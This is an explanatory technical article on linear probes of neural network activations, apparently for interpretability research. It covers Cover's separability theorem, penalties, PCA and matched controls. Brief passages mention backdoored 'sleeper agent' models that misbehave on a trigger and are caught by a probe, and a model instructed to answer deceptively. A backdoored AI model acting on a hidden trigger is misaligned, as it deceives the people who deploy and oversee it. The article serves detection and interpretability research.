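# Why linear probes separate almost any two labels, and how matched controls measure the excess

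## Linear probes and the different meanings of "separable"

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to see whether it can predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is polite. The network itself stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe near the input misclassified 94 percent of validation images, while a probe on the last block misclassified 31 percent. The categories became easier to separate with depth, although the network was not explicitly trained to separate them at the intermediate layers.

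Researchers now apply the same method to language models. High scores are easy to get there, but they are hard to interpret, partly because "separable" can mean any of four claims of very different strength.

### From a prompt to a row of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps for each token a vector of thousands of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of layer ℓ as

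h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

leaving out some rescaling steps. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term transforms each position on its own, starting from h′_ℓ, the stream after attention has made its addition. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. Traces of the word itself, the length of the text, its topic and its format can all sit in the same few thousand coordinates, next to whatever property a researcher has in mind.

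Each activation vector is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Probes often use the last token, because attention at that position can access the whole prompt. One of the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead scores every position and averages the scores.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about politeness. She writes 20 templates, each a fixed sentence with one gap. Ten are polite ("Could you please tell me how many people live in ...?") and ten are blunt ("Population of ..., now."). She fills each gap with ten city names in turn, which makes 200 prompts, and runs them through a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the same as Meta's Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, she keeps the last token's vector at one middle layer. These vectors form a matrix X with n = 200 rows and d =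 4,096 columns. The probe's only data are X and the labels y, which are +1 for polite prompts and −1 for blunt ones.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Every linear probe computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and predicts "polite" when the score is above zero. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the 4,096-dimensional space in two. The usual probes differ only in how they set w and b.

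Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the weights that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖².

The sum is large when training examples lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane or only just on the right side. The second term penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ.

Ridge regression treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to predict and minimises the squared error with the same kind of penalty:

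Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

When the two classes are equal in size and each column of X has mean zero, the solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The matrix to invert is only 200 by 200, so ridge regression takes very little compute even with 4,096 columns.

The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all. With μ₊ the average polite vector and μ₋ the average blunt one,

w = μ₊ − μ₋ and b = −½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋),

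which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

These probes can point in quite different directions on the same data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case in which activations vary along both a truth direction and the direction of an unrelated feature, and the two are not at right angles. If the data are separable, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the hyperplane with the widest margin, which it reaches by tilting away from the truth direction to cancel the other feature. The difference of means stays on the truth direction. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression uses all the training examples, not only the two class means, so it can separate classes whose means are a poor guide to where they differ.

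Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This is the classical linear discriminant, which they recommend only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. With 200 prompts it can't be computed directly, because a 4,096 by 4,096 covariance matrix estimated from 200 rows has no inverse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) handles the same problem, at 2,304 dimensions, by first reducing the activations to the 200 directions in which they vary most.

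### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A test set of 20 polite and 20 blunt prompts has 400 polite-blunt pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that 360 of them are in the right order. Chance is 0.5 for both measures when the classes are balanced.

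If every score in the test set shifts upwards by the same amount, AUROC does not change, but accuracy may drop to chance because all the prompts now land on the polite side. Such shifts happen in practice when a probe is applied to a new kind of text. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives a formula for AUROC when the scores within each class follow a bell curve, AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the spread of scores within a class. An SNR of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the two classes have equal spreads and the threshold is at the midpoint, the same probe has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 0.84. For the same separation, a paper that reports AUROC will therefore tend to show higher numbers than one that reports accuracy.

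### Four claims behind one word

The weakest claim is training separability, which means that some hyperplane puts all 200 prompts on their correct sides. In the politeness example, this is almost certain before anyone runs the model. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 200 equations, w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, in 4,097 unknowns, and a solution exists whenever the 200 vectors are linearly independent. This is true even if the labels are assigned by coin flips. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the exact count of labellings that a hyperplane can fit. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, as large networks can when they fit random labels, and that its measurements would then be meaningless. For Inception v3, an image network in which most of the probed layers had more than 100,000 features, they gave each probe a random 1,000 of them.

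A stronger claim is that the probe is accurate on held-out items from a random split. The researcher trains on 160 prompts and tests on the other 40. A score of 98 percent shows that the polite and blunt prompts differ in some way that carries over from the training prompts to the test prompts. That difference could be politeness, but it could also be length, a question mark, the word "please", or the identity of the 20 templates. A random split leaves about eight of each template's ten prompts in the training set, so a probe that had only learned which templates go with which label would pass this test easily.

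To rule that out, she can use grouped cross-validation, training on 16 templates, testing on the other four, and rotating until every template has been tested. The probe then gains nothing from recognising a familiar frame, but it can still use length if polite frames tend to be longer than blunt ones. Ten prompts that share a frame are also near-copies, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200.

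The most demanding claim is that the probe also works on new data that share only the concept with the training set. To test this, she might collect 100 e-mails sent to a city office, have readers rate them as polite or blunt, select them so that length does not track the rating, and score them with the old probe without retraining it. Success would be much harder to explain without politeness, but the probe could still be detecting the word "please", which also appears in polite e-mails.

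A medical example shows how much these claims can differ in practice. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with its correct answer and with a wrong one. They trained logistic probes to tell the two apart, keeping both versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on 100 unseen questions was 0.802. AUROC fell by 0.045 when probes trained on seven medical specialties were tested on eight others, and by an average of 0.104 when the unseen questions were phrased in a patient's language, clinical shorthand or internet slang. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, it fell by 0.20, to about 0.6.

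The 0.802 is probably a little too high, since Mishra and colleagues tried every second layer and reported the one that did best on the test questions themselves. The ordering of the losses looks more reliable. Across four models, the average loss was 0.095 from rewriting and 0.21 on MedMCQA, and other rules for picking the layer did not close that gap. A difference-of-means probe lost about as much from rewriting as the logistic one did, so the choice of probe does not explain that loss. Recasting 100 MedMCQA items in the MedQA style did not change the AUROC, so the question format does not explain the loss on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by elimination and did not measure it. The loss on a third exam set was only 0.12, so "works on new data" can mean different things depending on which data a researcher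 picks.

### What random labels can and cannot do

A linear probe can separate almost any two labels in its training data when examples are few compared with dimensions. But if each independent item gets a random label, the training labels carry no information about the held-out ones, and the expected held-out accuracy is 50 percent however many dimensions the probe has. On 40 test prompts, chance alone would produce 75 percent or better about once in 900 tries. Mishra and colleagues checked this by training probes on shuffled labels and found a mean AUROC of 0.488.

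The number of dimensions therefore does not explain high held-out accuracy. The training and test items must share a regularity that correlates with the label, but we don't yet know which one.

A probe can predict arbitrary labels on held-out prompts if the labels are not independent across prompts. If the researcher flips one coin per template, so that all ten prompts from a template get the same label, a probe can score far above chance on a random split, because the training set includes prompts from each template with the same label. The score falls back to chance when whole templates are held out. Natural text has the same problem in a less obvious form, because two collections of text usually differ in more than one way.

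A contrast arm is a second comparison whose two sets differ in a control concept instead of the target concept. It is built like the target comparison and run through the same pipeline. Separability in the target comparison is evidence about the target concept only to the extent that it exceeds separability in the contrast arm.

### Decodable and used

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended concept shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property from a language model's representations and measuring how its word predictions changed, and found that high probing performance did not mean that the model relied on the property. The simplest form of removal, as Barez and colleagues describe it, subtracts from each activation vector its component along the probe's direction w. Removal can damage neighbouring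 information, which makes the property look more important than it is. It can also make the property look less important than it is, because the predictions may not change if the model has a second copy of the information.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into many separate features, and ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 percent of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe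 flipped about 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. The features that only the probe weighted heavily therefore had some effect on the answer, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest. These results come from one layer of one model on one narrow task.

For some purposes decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe detected triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many other directions would also have separated them.

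## Random labels in thousands of dimensions

Once the examples outnumber the probe's weights, counting equations and unknowns is no longer enough to tell whether a labelling is separable. This happens when a researcher collects many thousands of prompts or reduces the activations to 50 directions. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem applies in both cases.

### Cover's count

Take n points in d dimensions and label each one + or −, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. If the points are in general position, a condition explained below, the number of labellings that some hyperplane separates is

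C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d} (n−1 choose k),

where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n − 1, and is zero when k is larger than n − 1. The exact positions of the points make no difference. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, give Cover's own version, which is for hyperplanes through the origin and stops the sum at d − 1. A probe also has the constant b, which acts like one more coordinate that equals 1 for every point, so the sum gains a term.

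The proof adds the points one at a time. Suppose n points have a separable labelling and a new point arrives. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force that preceded the 1965 paper, showed that the new point can take either label if and only if some hyperplane separates the old points and also passes through the new one. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains why: a tiny shift of that hyperplane puts the new point on whichever side one likes. Such a labelling therefore produces two separable labellings of n + 1 points. If no hyperplane of this kind exists, the new point's label is forced and the old labelling produces only one. Making the hyperplane pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same counting problem in d − 1 dimensions. Hence

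C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

The recursion starts from C(1, d) = 2, because a single point can take either label. It also uses C(n, 0) = 2, because with no coordinates the constant b gives every point the same label. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the sum above.

The four corners of a square, named A, B, C and D in order, give a quick check. A line can separate all 8 labellings of A, B and C, and for C(3, 1) = 6 of these a separating line can also pass through D. The total is 8 + 6 = 14 out of 16. In the other two labellings of A, B and C, B has the opposite label to A and C. Any line that separates B from A and C leaves D on the side of A and C, so D can never take B's label. The two missing labellings therefore give A and C one label and B and D the other.

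Logicians call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or". The scores also explain why no line can separate it. In a square, A + C = B + D, so the scores of A and C have the same sum as those of B and D, and one pair cannot both be positive while the other pair are both negative. If the fourth point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, 14 labellings are still separable, but the two that fail give the inner point one label and the outer three the other.

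### From certain to nearly impossible

The share of labellings that are separable, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. If n is at most d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labelling is separable. If n = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half.

| Dimensions d | Examples n | Share of labellings that are separable |
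|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 400 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 8,000 | 0.985 |
| 4,096 | 8,194 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 8,400 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 51 | 1 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 120 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 200 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

With 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane fits each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) possible labellings, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence about the labels. In 50 dimensions, 100 prompts with coin-flip labels are separable slightly more than half the time, but with 200 prompts the chance is below one in a trillion. A perfect fit to those 200 prompts would mean the labels are related to the activations, though the relation could be to length or format.

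Cover also asked how many random points with coin-flip labels can be added, one at a time, before they stop being separable. The average is two points per adjustable weight, which he called the separating capacity. For a probe with an offset, that is 102 points in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 10. In 4,096 dimensions it is 8,194 points, with a standard deviation of about 91, so the change from nearly always to nearly never separable is much more abrupt relative to the number of points.

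### General position, and how real prompts break it

In the plane, points are in general position if no three lie on a line. In d dimensions, no d + 1 points may share a hyperplane, and if there are d + 1 points or fewer, none may lie in the flat surface that the others span. Cover noted that points drawn independently from a distribution meet such a condition with probability one if and only if every hyperplane has probability zero. This is true of a bell curve in 4,096 dimensions, but a set of prompts may not give points in general position, because researchers often reuse text.

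If 10 of the 400 prompts are exact copies of 10 others, each copy has the same activation vector as its original. A hyperplane can then separate the labels only if both prompts in every pair have the same label. When coin flips set the labels, this happens with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so the share of labelings that are separable drops from 1 to about 0.001.

The politeness prompts can have the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose all 100 polite prompts end in a question mark and all 100 blunt ones end in a full stop. In a model that adds no position information to its embeddings, the last token's vector then takes only two values before the first layer. A hyperplane can separate the true labels, but hyperplanes can produce only 4 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings.

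Activations may also fill fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Pastore and colleagues point out that if k coordinates have the same value for every point, the theorem applies with d − k in place of d. More generally, the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the points. Within that subspace, *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives Cover's sum as an upper bound on the number of separable labelings, whether or not the points are in general position. The exact number is harder to find when they are not, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes.

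If each politeness vector were exactly a template vector plus a city vector, the 200 vectors from 20 templates and 10 cities would span at most 19 + 9 = 28 dimensions, and by the upper bound fewer than one labelling in 10²⁵ would be separable. The four vectors from any two templates and two cities would form a parallelogram, which rules out the XOR pattern, as in the square. But polite against blunt would normally still be separable, because that label depends only on the template. The probe's success would then not depend on the number of coordinates.

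Real activations probably only approximate this structure, since later layers combine template and city in ways that a sum does not capture. Even small departures from it can affect exact separability. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, observe that multiplying the data by any invertible matrix does not change whether a separating hyperplane exists. A direction with a millionth of the typical variance therefore counts as much as any other, although using it requires very large weights, which a ridge penalty discourages. Separable training sets seem to be common in language models. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports them for 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

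### Why held-out accuracy stays at one half

Held-out accuracy stays at one half with independent coin-flip labels because the training labels carry no information about the held-out ones. Cover reached a related conclusion from geometry. He called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training set put it on the + side and others on the − side. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d), by the same argument as the recursion. When n is no larger than d, both counts are 2ⁿ and the probability is 1, so after 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the 401st is always ambiguous. For large d, the probability stays close to 1 up to two training points per dimension and then falls slowly. At ten points per dimension, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

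Whether 400 training prompts are labeled by politeness or by coin flips, some probe that fits every label will classify the next prompt as polite, and another will classify it as blunt. Good held-out accuracy must therefore come from something Cover's count leaves out. He named two candidates: patterns in the same category tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane midway between the categories.

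### Which separating direction the probe finds

If a hyperplane separates a finite training set without touching any point, slightly tilted copies of it do too, so a separable set has infinitely many separating directions. With 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the separating direction can change by much more than a slight tilt, because at least 3,696 independent directions are at right angles to every training vector. Adding any multiple of one of them to w leaves all 400 training scores unchanged but can change the score of a new prompt by any amount.

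Which of these probes a researcher gets depends on the fitting method. One option is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the ridge solution with the penalty set to zero. It is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score exactly equal to its label, +1 or −1. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses it to show that training data are separable with high probability when dimensions far outnumber examples.

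Unpenalised logistic regression approaches a different solution, the maximum-margin direction, which makes the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point as large as possible. Leaving out the offset, this is the vector ŵ that minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size gets there from any starting point. After t steps the weights are

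w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) becomes negligible compared with log t. The length of w(t) grows without limit while its direction settles on that of ŵ.

The weights diverge because, once w separates the data, doubling it doubles every example's margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ) and so lowers every term log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) of the loss. Scaling w up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite w makes it exactly zero.

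The direction converges because eventually only the examples nearest to the hyperplane affect its orientation. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 10 and 11, the nearer one contributes about 2.7 times as much. If the weights then grow tenfold, the margins become 100 and 110, and the nearer example contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much.

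Gradient descent takes a very long time to approach the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance to that direction falls like 1/log t for almost every dataset. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but the error in direction by a factor of only about two. A probe whose training stopped early can therefore have a tiny loss and still be some way from the maximum-margin direction. The result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can end up in a different direction. Treating the offset b as an additional coordinate also changes the limit slightly, because the squared norm being minimised then includes b².

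Statisticians say that in this situation the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. This estimate is the w that makes the observed labels most probable, which is also the w that minimises the unpenalised logistic loss. Candès and Sur recall a classical result that it exists only if the two classes overlap, meaning that no hyperplane separates them, even if points are allowed to lie on the hyperplane. Software still returns weights because it stops after a set number of steps or when the loss barely changes. On separable data, the size of those weights depends largely on the stopping rule.

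For balanced labels that are independent of the features, Cover's work implies that the estimate stops existing when d/n rises above one half. Candès and Sur derived the boundary for other kinds of labels, assuming that the features follow a bell curve. The boundary drops as the features become more predictive of the label or as one class becomes more common than the other. If 90 percent of examples belong to one class, the boundary is at d/n = 0.255, so even random labels are separable up to almost four examples per dimension, twice as many as with balanced classes. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. A researcher probing for a rare property can therefore expect perfect training accuracy at many more examples per dimension than the table above suggests.

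### 148 concepts, all separable

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested what such probes learn in ResNet-50, the photograph classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed. Each probe's input was the output of the first block in the network's last stage, about 100,000 numbers at the standard image size. The images came from Broden, a collection that marks the outline of each object, and the concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept they trained an unpenalised logistic probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on another 100 of each.

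All 148 training sets were perfectly separable. By Cover's count, almost any labelling of 100 distinct images is separable in so many dimensions, so this result gives no information about the concepts. The distribution of the probe's weights depended on the training algorithm. The weights mostly clustered around zero with gradient descent, but tended to form two separate humps with Adam on the same kind of data.

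Held-out accuracy averaged 81 percent, so the probes had learned something that applied to new images. To test whether this was the object itself, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built a second probe for each concept without using any images of it. They ran the first probe on more images that lacked the object and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged as containing it. They trained the second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 negatives. The second probes averaged 74 percent accuracy at separating images with the actual object from images without it. The directions of the two probes for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

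The 0.62 probably overstates how much the original probes relied on irrelevant features. Both probes in each pair used the same 50 negatives, which by itself makes their directions more similar. The first probe also selected the second one's positive examples, so the second partly copies whatever the first had learned, including any real features of the object. An animal that looks like a horse might also count as a false positive, even though its resemblance to a horse isn't really a spurious feature.

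A test with changed backgrounds is more convincing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object in each test image and replaced everything around it with a random scene that did not contain the concept. Over five repetitions, the logistic probes' mean accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Difference-of-means probes fell from 0.804 to 0.535. The pasted images look unnatural, which may itself have reduced accuracy. But probes trained using the object outlines fell only from 0.633 to 0.590, so this is unlikely to explain most of the drop. Only about 16 percent of the logistic probes' positive evidence came from inside the object's outline. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky.

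The directions did have some connection to their concepts. Moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, against roughly 50 percent for most unrelated categories. The logistic probes' accuracy kept improving up to 250 training images per class. The difference-of-means probes did not improve in the same way, probably because one photograph of a horse on a beach has little effect on an average over many horses in fields.

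## Penalties and principal components: what a smaller probe changes

Many hyperplanes can fit the same training set. To narrow the choice, researchers usually penalise large weights or reduce the activations to a few dozen or a few hundred directions before training the probe. Both methods make noise harder to fit, but they don't depend on what the labels mean, so there is no reason to expect either to remove a confound.

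### How ridge regression shrinks each direction

The singular value decomposition writes the activation matrix as a sum over directions, X = Σⱼ sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. The vⱼ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The unit vector uⱼ lists where each prompt lies along vⱼ, and the singular value sⱼ measures how widely the prompts spread in that direction. If the columns of X have mean zero, the variance along vⱼ is sⱼ²/n, and the 200 politeness prompts have at most 199 nonzero singular values.

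In the ridge solution w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, the inverse divides the part of y along uⱼ by sⱼ² + λ, and Xᵀ multiplies it by sⱼ. Hence

w = Σⱼ [sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)] · (uⱼ·y / sⱼ) vⱼ.

Without the factor in square brackets, this is the unpenalised solution. The factor is close to 1 when s² is much larger than λ, one half when the two are equal, and close to 0 when s² is much smaller. For a matrix with five singular values, the factors are:

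| Singular value s | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 25 | Keeping the top two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.45 | 1.49 | 2 |

Suppose the labels have an equal component along each of the five uⱼ. Without a penalty, the weight on the narrowest direction is 20 times the weight on the widest, because the probe has to magnify small differences to fit the labels. At λ = 25, the widest direction has four times the weight of the narrowest. As λ grows further, ridge regression becomes a difference-of-means probe, because w becomes proportional to Xᵀy, which for balanced classes is proportional to the difference of class means. The same is true of penalised logistic regression.

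### Effective degrees of freedom

The sum of the factors is the probe's effective degrees of freedom. It equals the number of nonzero singular values with no penalty and falls towards zero as λ grows. In the example, a penalty of 1 leaves 3.45 of the original 5, and a penalty of 25 leaves 1.49.

The sum also measures how closely the probe fits arbitrary labels. If coin flips set the labels, the product of a training example's label and its score averages df/n, where df is the effective degrees of freedom and n is the number of training examples. An exact fit would give 1. With 200 prompts and df = 20, the average is only 0.1. (This leaves out the offset, which adds one degree of freedom.)

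Training accuracy can nevertheless stay high, because an example counts as correct whenever its score has the right sign. For example, 200 rows of independent bell-curve noise in 4,096 dimensions have singular values of similar size. A penalty of λ = 4,096 leaves between about 38 and 60 percent of every component and cuts the effective degrees of freedom to just under 100. But the scores all shrink by roughly the same proportion, so the probe still classifies every training example correctly, even with coin-flip labels. A least-squares probe restricted to 100 of the principal components has about the same degrees of freedom but would get only around 84 percent of coin-flip labels right. The singular values must differ a good deal before a penalty changes which labellings a probe can fit.

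### Principal components as an all-or-nothing penalty

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. For centred data these are the same vⱼ, ordered by singular value. Training a least-squares probe on the first k components gives those components a factor of 1 and the rest a factor of 0, as in the last column of the table. The probe therefore has k effective degrees of freedom.

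A researcher can convert the resulting weights back into a vector in the full activation space, but that vector has no component in the discarded directions. If the concept lies in those directions, no amount of training data will recover it. Suppose activations vary along direction A with a standard deviation of 10, and this variation is unrelated to politeness. Along direction B, polite prompts lie around +1 and blunt ones around −1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25. A probe that uses B makes about three errors in 100,000. But the total variance is 1.06 along B and 100 along A, so PCA with one component keeps A and discards B, and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

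PCA ranks directions by total variance, but a probe depends on how large the gap between the classes is relative to the spread within them. Keeping only the top components can therefore discard a direction that separates the classes well. Ridge regression shrinks directions but never removes one entirely. With 200 prompts and λ = 200, it would still keep about half of the component along B and classify almost perfectly.

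PCA does not use the labels, so the choice of components cannot overfit them, but a researcher should still fit PCA on the training folds only.

### Tuning the penalty

Choosing the penalty strength λ by hand is difficult because the right value depends on the layer, the dataset and the number of examples. *RAPTOR* proposes a logistic probe that tunes λ separately for each combination of model, layer and concept. Part of the case for a penalty is that 152 of 168 training sets were separable. *RAPTOR* fitted a linear classifier with a very weak penalty at each of 28 layers on six datasets and counted the cases with zero training error. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers on CounterFact, a set of factual statements, to all 28 on a set of sarcastic and ordinary news headlines.

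Some of these runs gave warnings that the fitting had not finished, and *RAPTOR* treats the test only as a diagnostic. The uncertainty mostly concerns the other 16 cases, because a classifier with no training errors has found a separating hyperplane, but one with errors may have stopped too early.

The tuning procedure uses 64 percent of the examples for training, 16 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training set, so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the penalty. It then fits the probe at 100 values of λ spanning a factor of one million, from the strongest penalty to the weakest, and keeps the value with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the stronger penalty if two values tie. Finally, it refits the probe on the training and validation examples together, with λ rescaled for the larger sample.

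*RAPTOR* compares this probe with a difference-of-means probe and with a logistic probe whose penalty is fixed at the default in the scikit-learn library. The accuracies below are averages over six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, at the layer that did best on the validation examples. Common-Claim contains general-knowledge statements, and Cities contains statements about where cities are.

| Probe | Accuracy, all six datasets | Common-Claim | Cities | Direction stability |
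|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 73.4% | 99.3% | 0.90 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 67.1% | 99.4% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 69.9% | 98.8% | 0.99 |

Tuning made no difference on Cities, where every probe was close to perfect, but it added six points on Common-Claim. The fixed-penalty probe did worse than the difference of means on Common-Claim in all six models, even though it has far more freedom to fit the data. We would expect this if the probe was fitting noise. xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, averaged 86.4 percent over the six datasets, almost the same as the tuned linear probe.

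Part of the tuned probe's small lead over xRFM depended on the random split. On CounterFact, the lead was 1.9 points when statements about the same subject could fall on both sides of the split, and it disappeared when they had to stay together. Accuracy rose for both methods with this grouping, from 84.3 to 85.8 percent for the tuned probe and from 82.3 to 85.8 for xRFM. This may be because the same subject occurs in both true and false statements, so a probe that has memorised a subject's label from one statement will often misclassify a statement with the opposite label.

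*RAPTOR* measured direction stability by dropping a random 20 percent of the training and validation examples, refitting the probe, and repeating this 20 times. The score is the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring sign. The table gives the median score over the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets, after averaging across layers. The tuned probe was more stable than the fixed-penalty probe in 15 of the 18.

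Any two of the reduced training sets share about 80 percent of their examples, so these figures overstate how similar the directions would be if the probes were trained on separate samples. The difference between penalties is still informative, because the overlap raised the similarity for both probes. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, though, since the difference-of-means probe was the most stable of the three but the least accurate.

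### Signal and noise in an idealised model

*RAPTOR* also analyses the penalty mathematically, in a model where the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and one true direction determines the probability of each label. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions d go to infinity, with n/d held fixed. The fitted weight vector splits into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is noise from the particular training sample.

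For a given amount of randomness in the labels, held-out accuracy depends only on the ratio α/σ. Accuracy is 50 percent when the ratio is zero and approaches the best achievable value as the ratio grows. Shrinking the whole weight vector doesn't change accuracy, because α and σ shrink by the same factor. A penalty helps only if it reduces the noise part proportionally more than the signal part, and increasing λ may raise accuracy over some ranges and lower it over others.

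The same two lengths determine stability. Two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of about

α²/(α² + σ²).

The similarity is 0.5 when the signal part is as long as the noise part, and 0.9 when the signal part is three times as long. Accuracy and stability should therefore rise and fall together in this model.

The difference-of-means results do not fit that pattern. A direction that hardly changes between samples but classifies less accurately probably has a consistent error, such as a component along an unrelated feature with high variance. The idealised model cannot represent this error, because it gives every direction the same variance. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from placing the threshold halfway between the two means.

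A test on real activations gave the theory modest support. *RAPTOR* varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared measured accuracy with a prediction based on the formula. The median rank correlation was 0.86. But for each combination, the paper used the value of λ that gave the highest correlation, and accuracy usually rises with more examples anyway. Many other formulas might therefore have done nearly as well.

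### Probes on 64 and 100 components

The most direct way to find out whether a probe needs thousands of dimensions is to remove most of them and test it again. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from requests for information, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. When they reduced the activations to 64 principal components, the difference-of-means probe's AUROC changed by less than one percentage point from its value in the full activation space, across models and layers.

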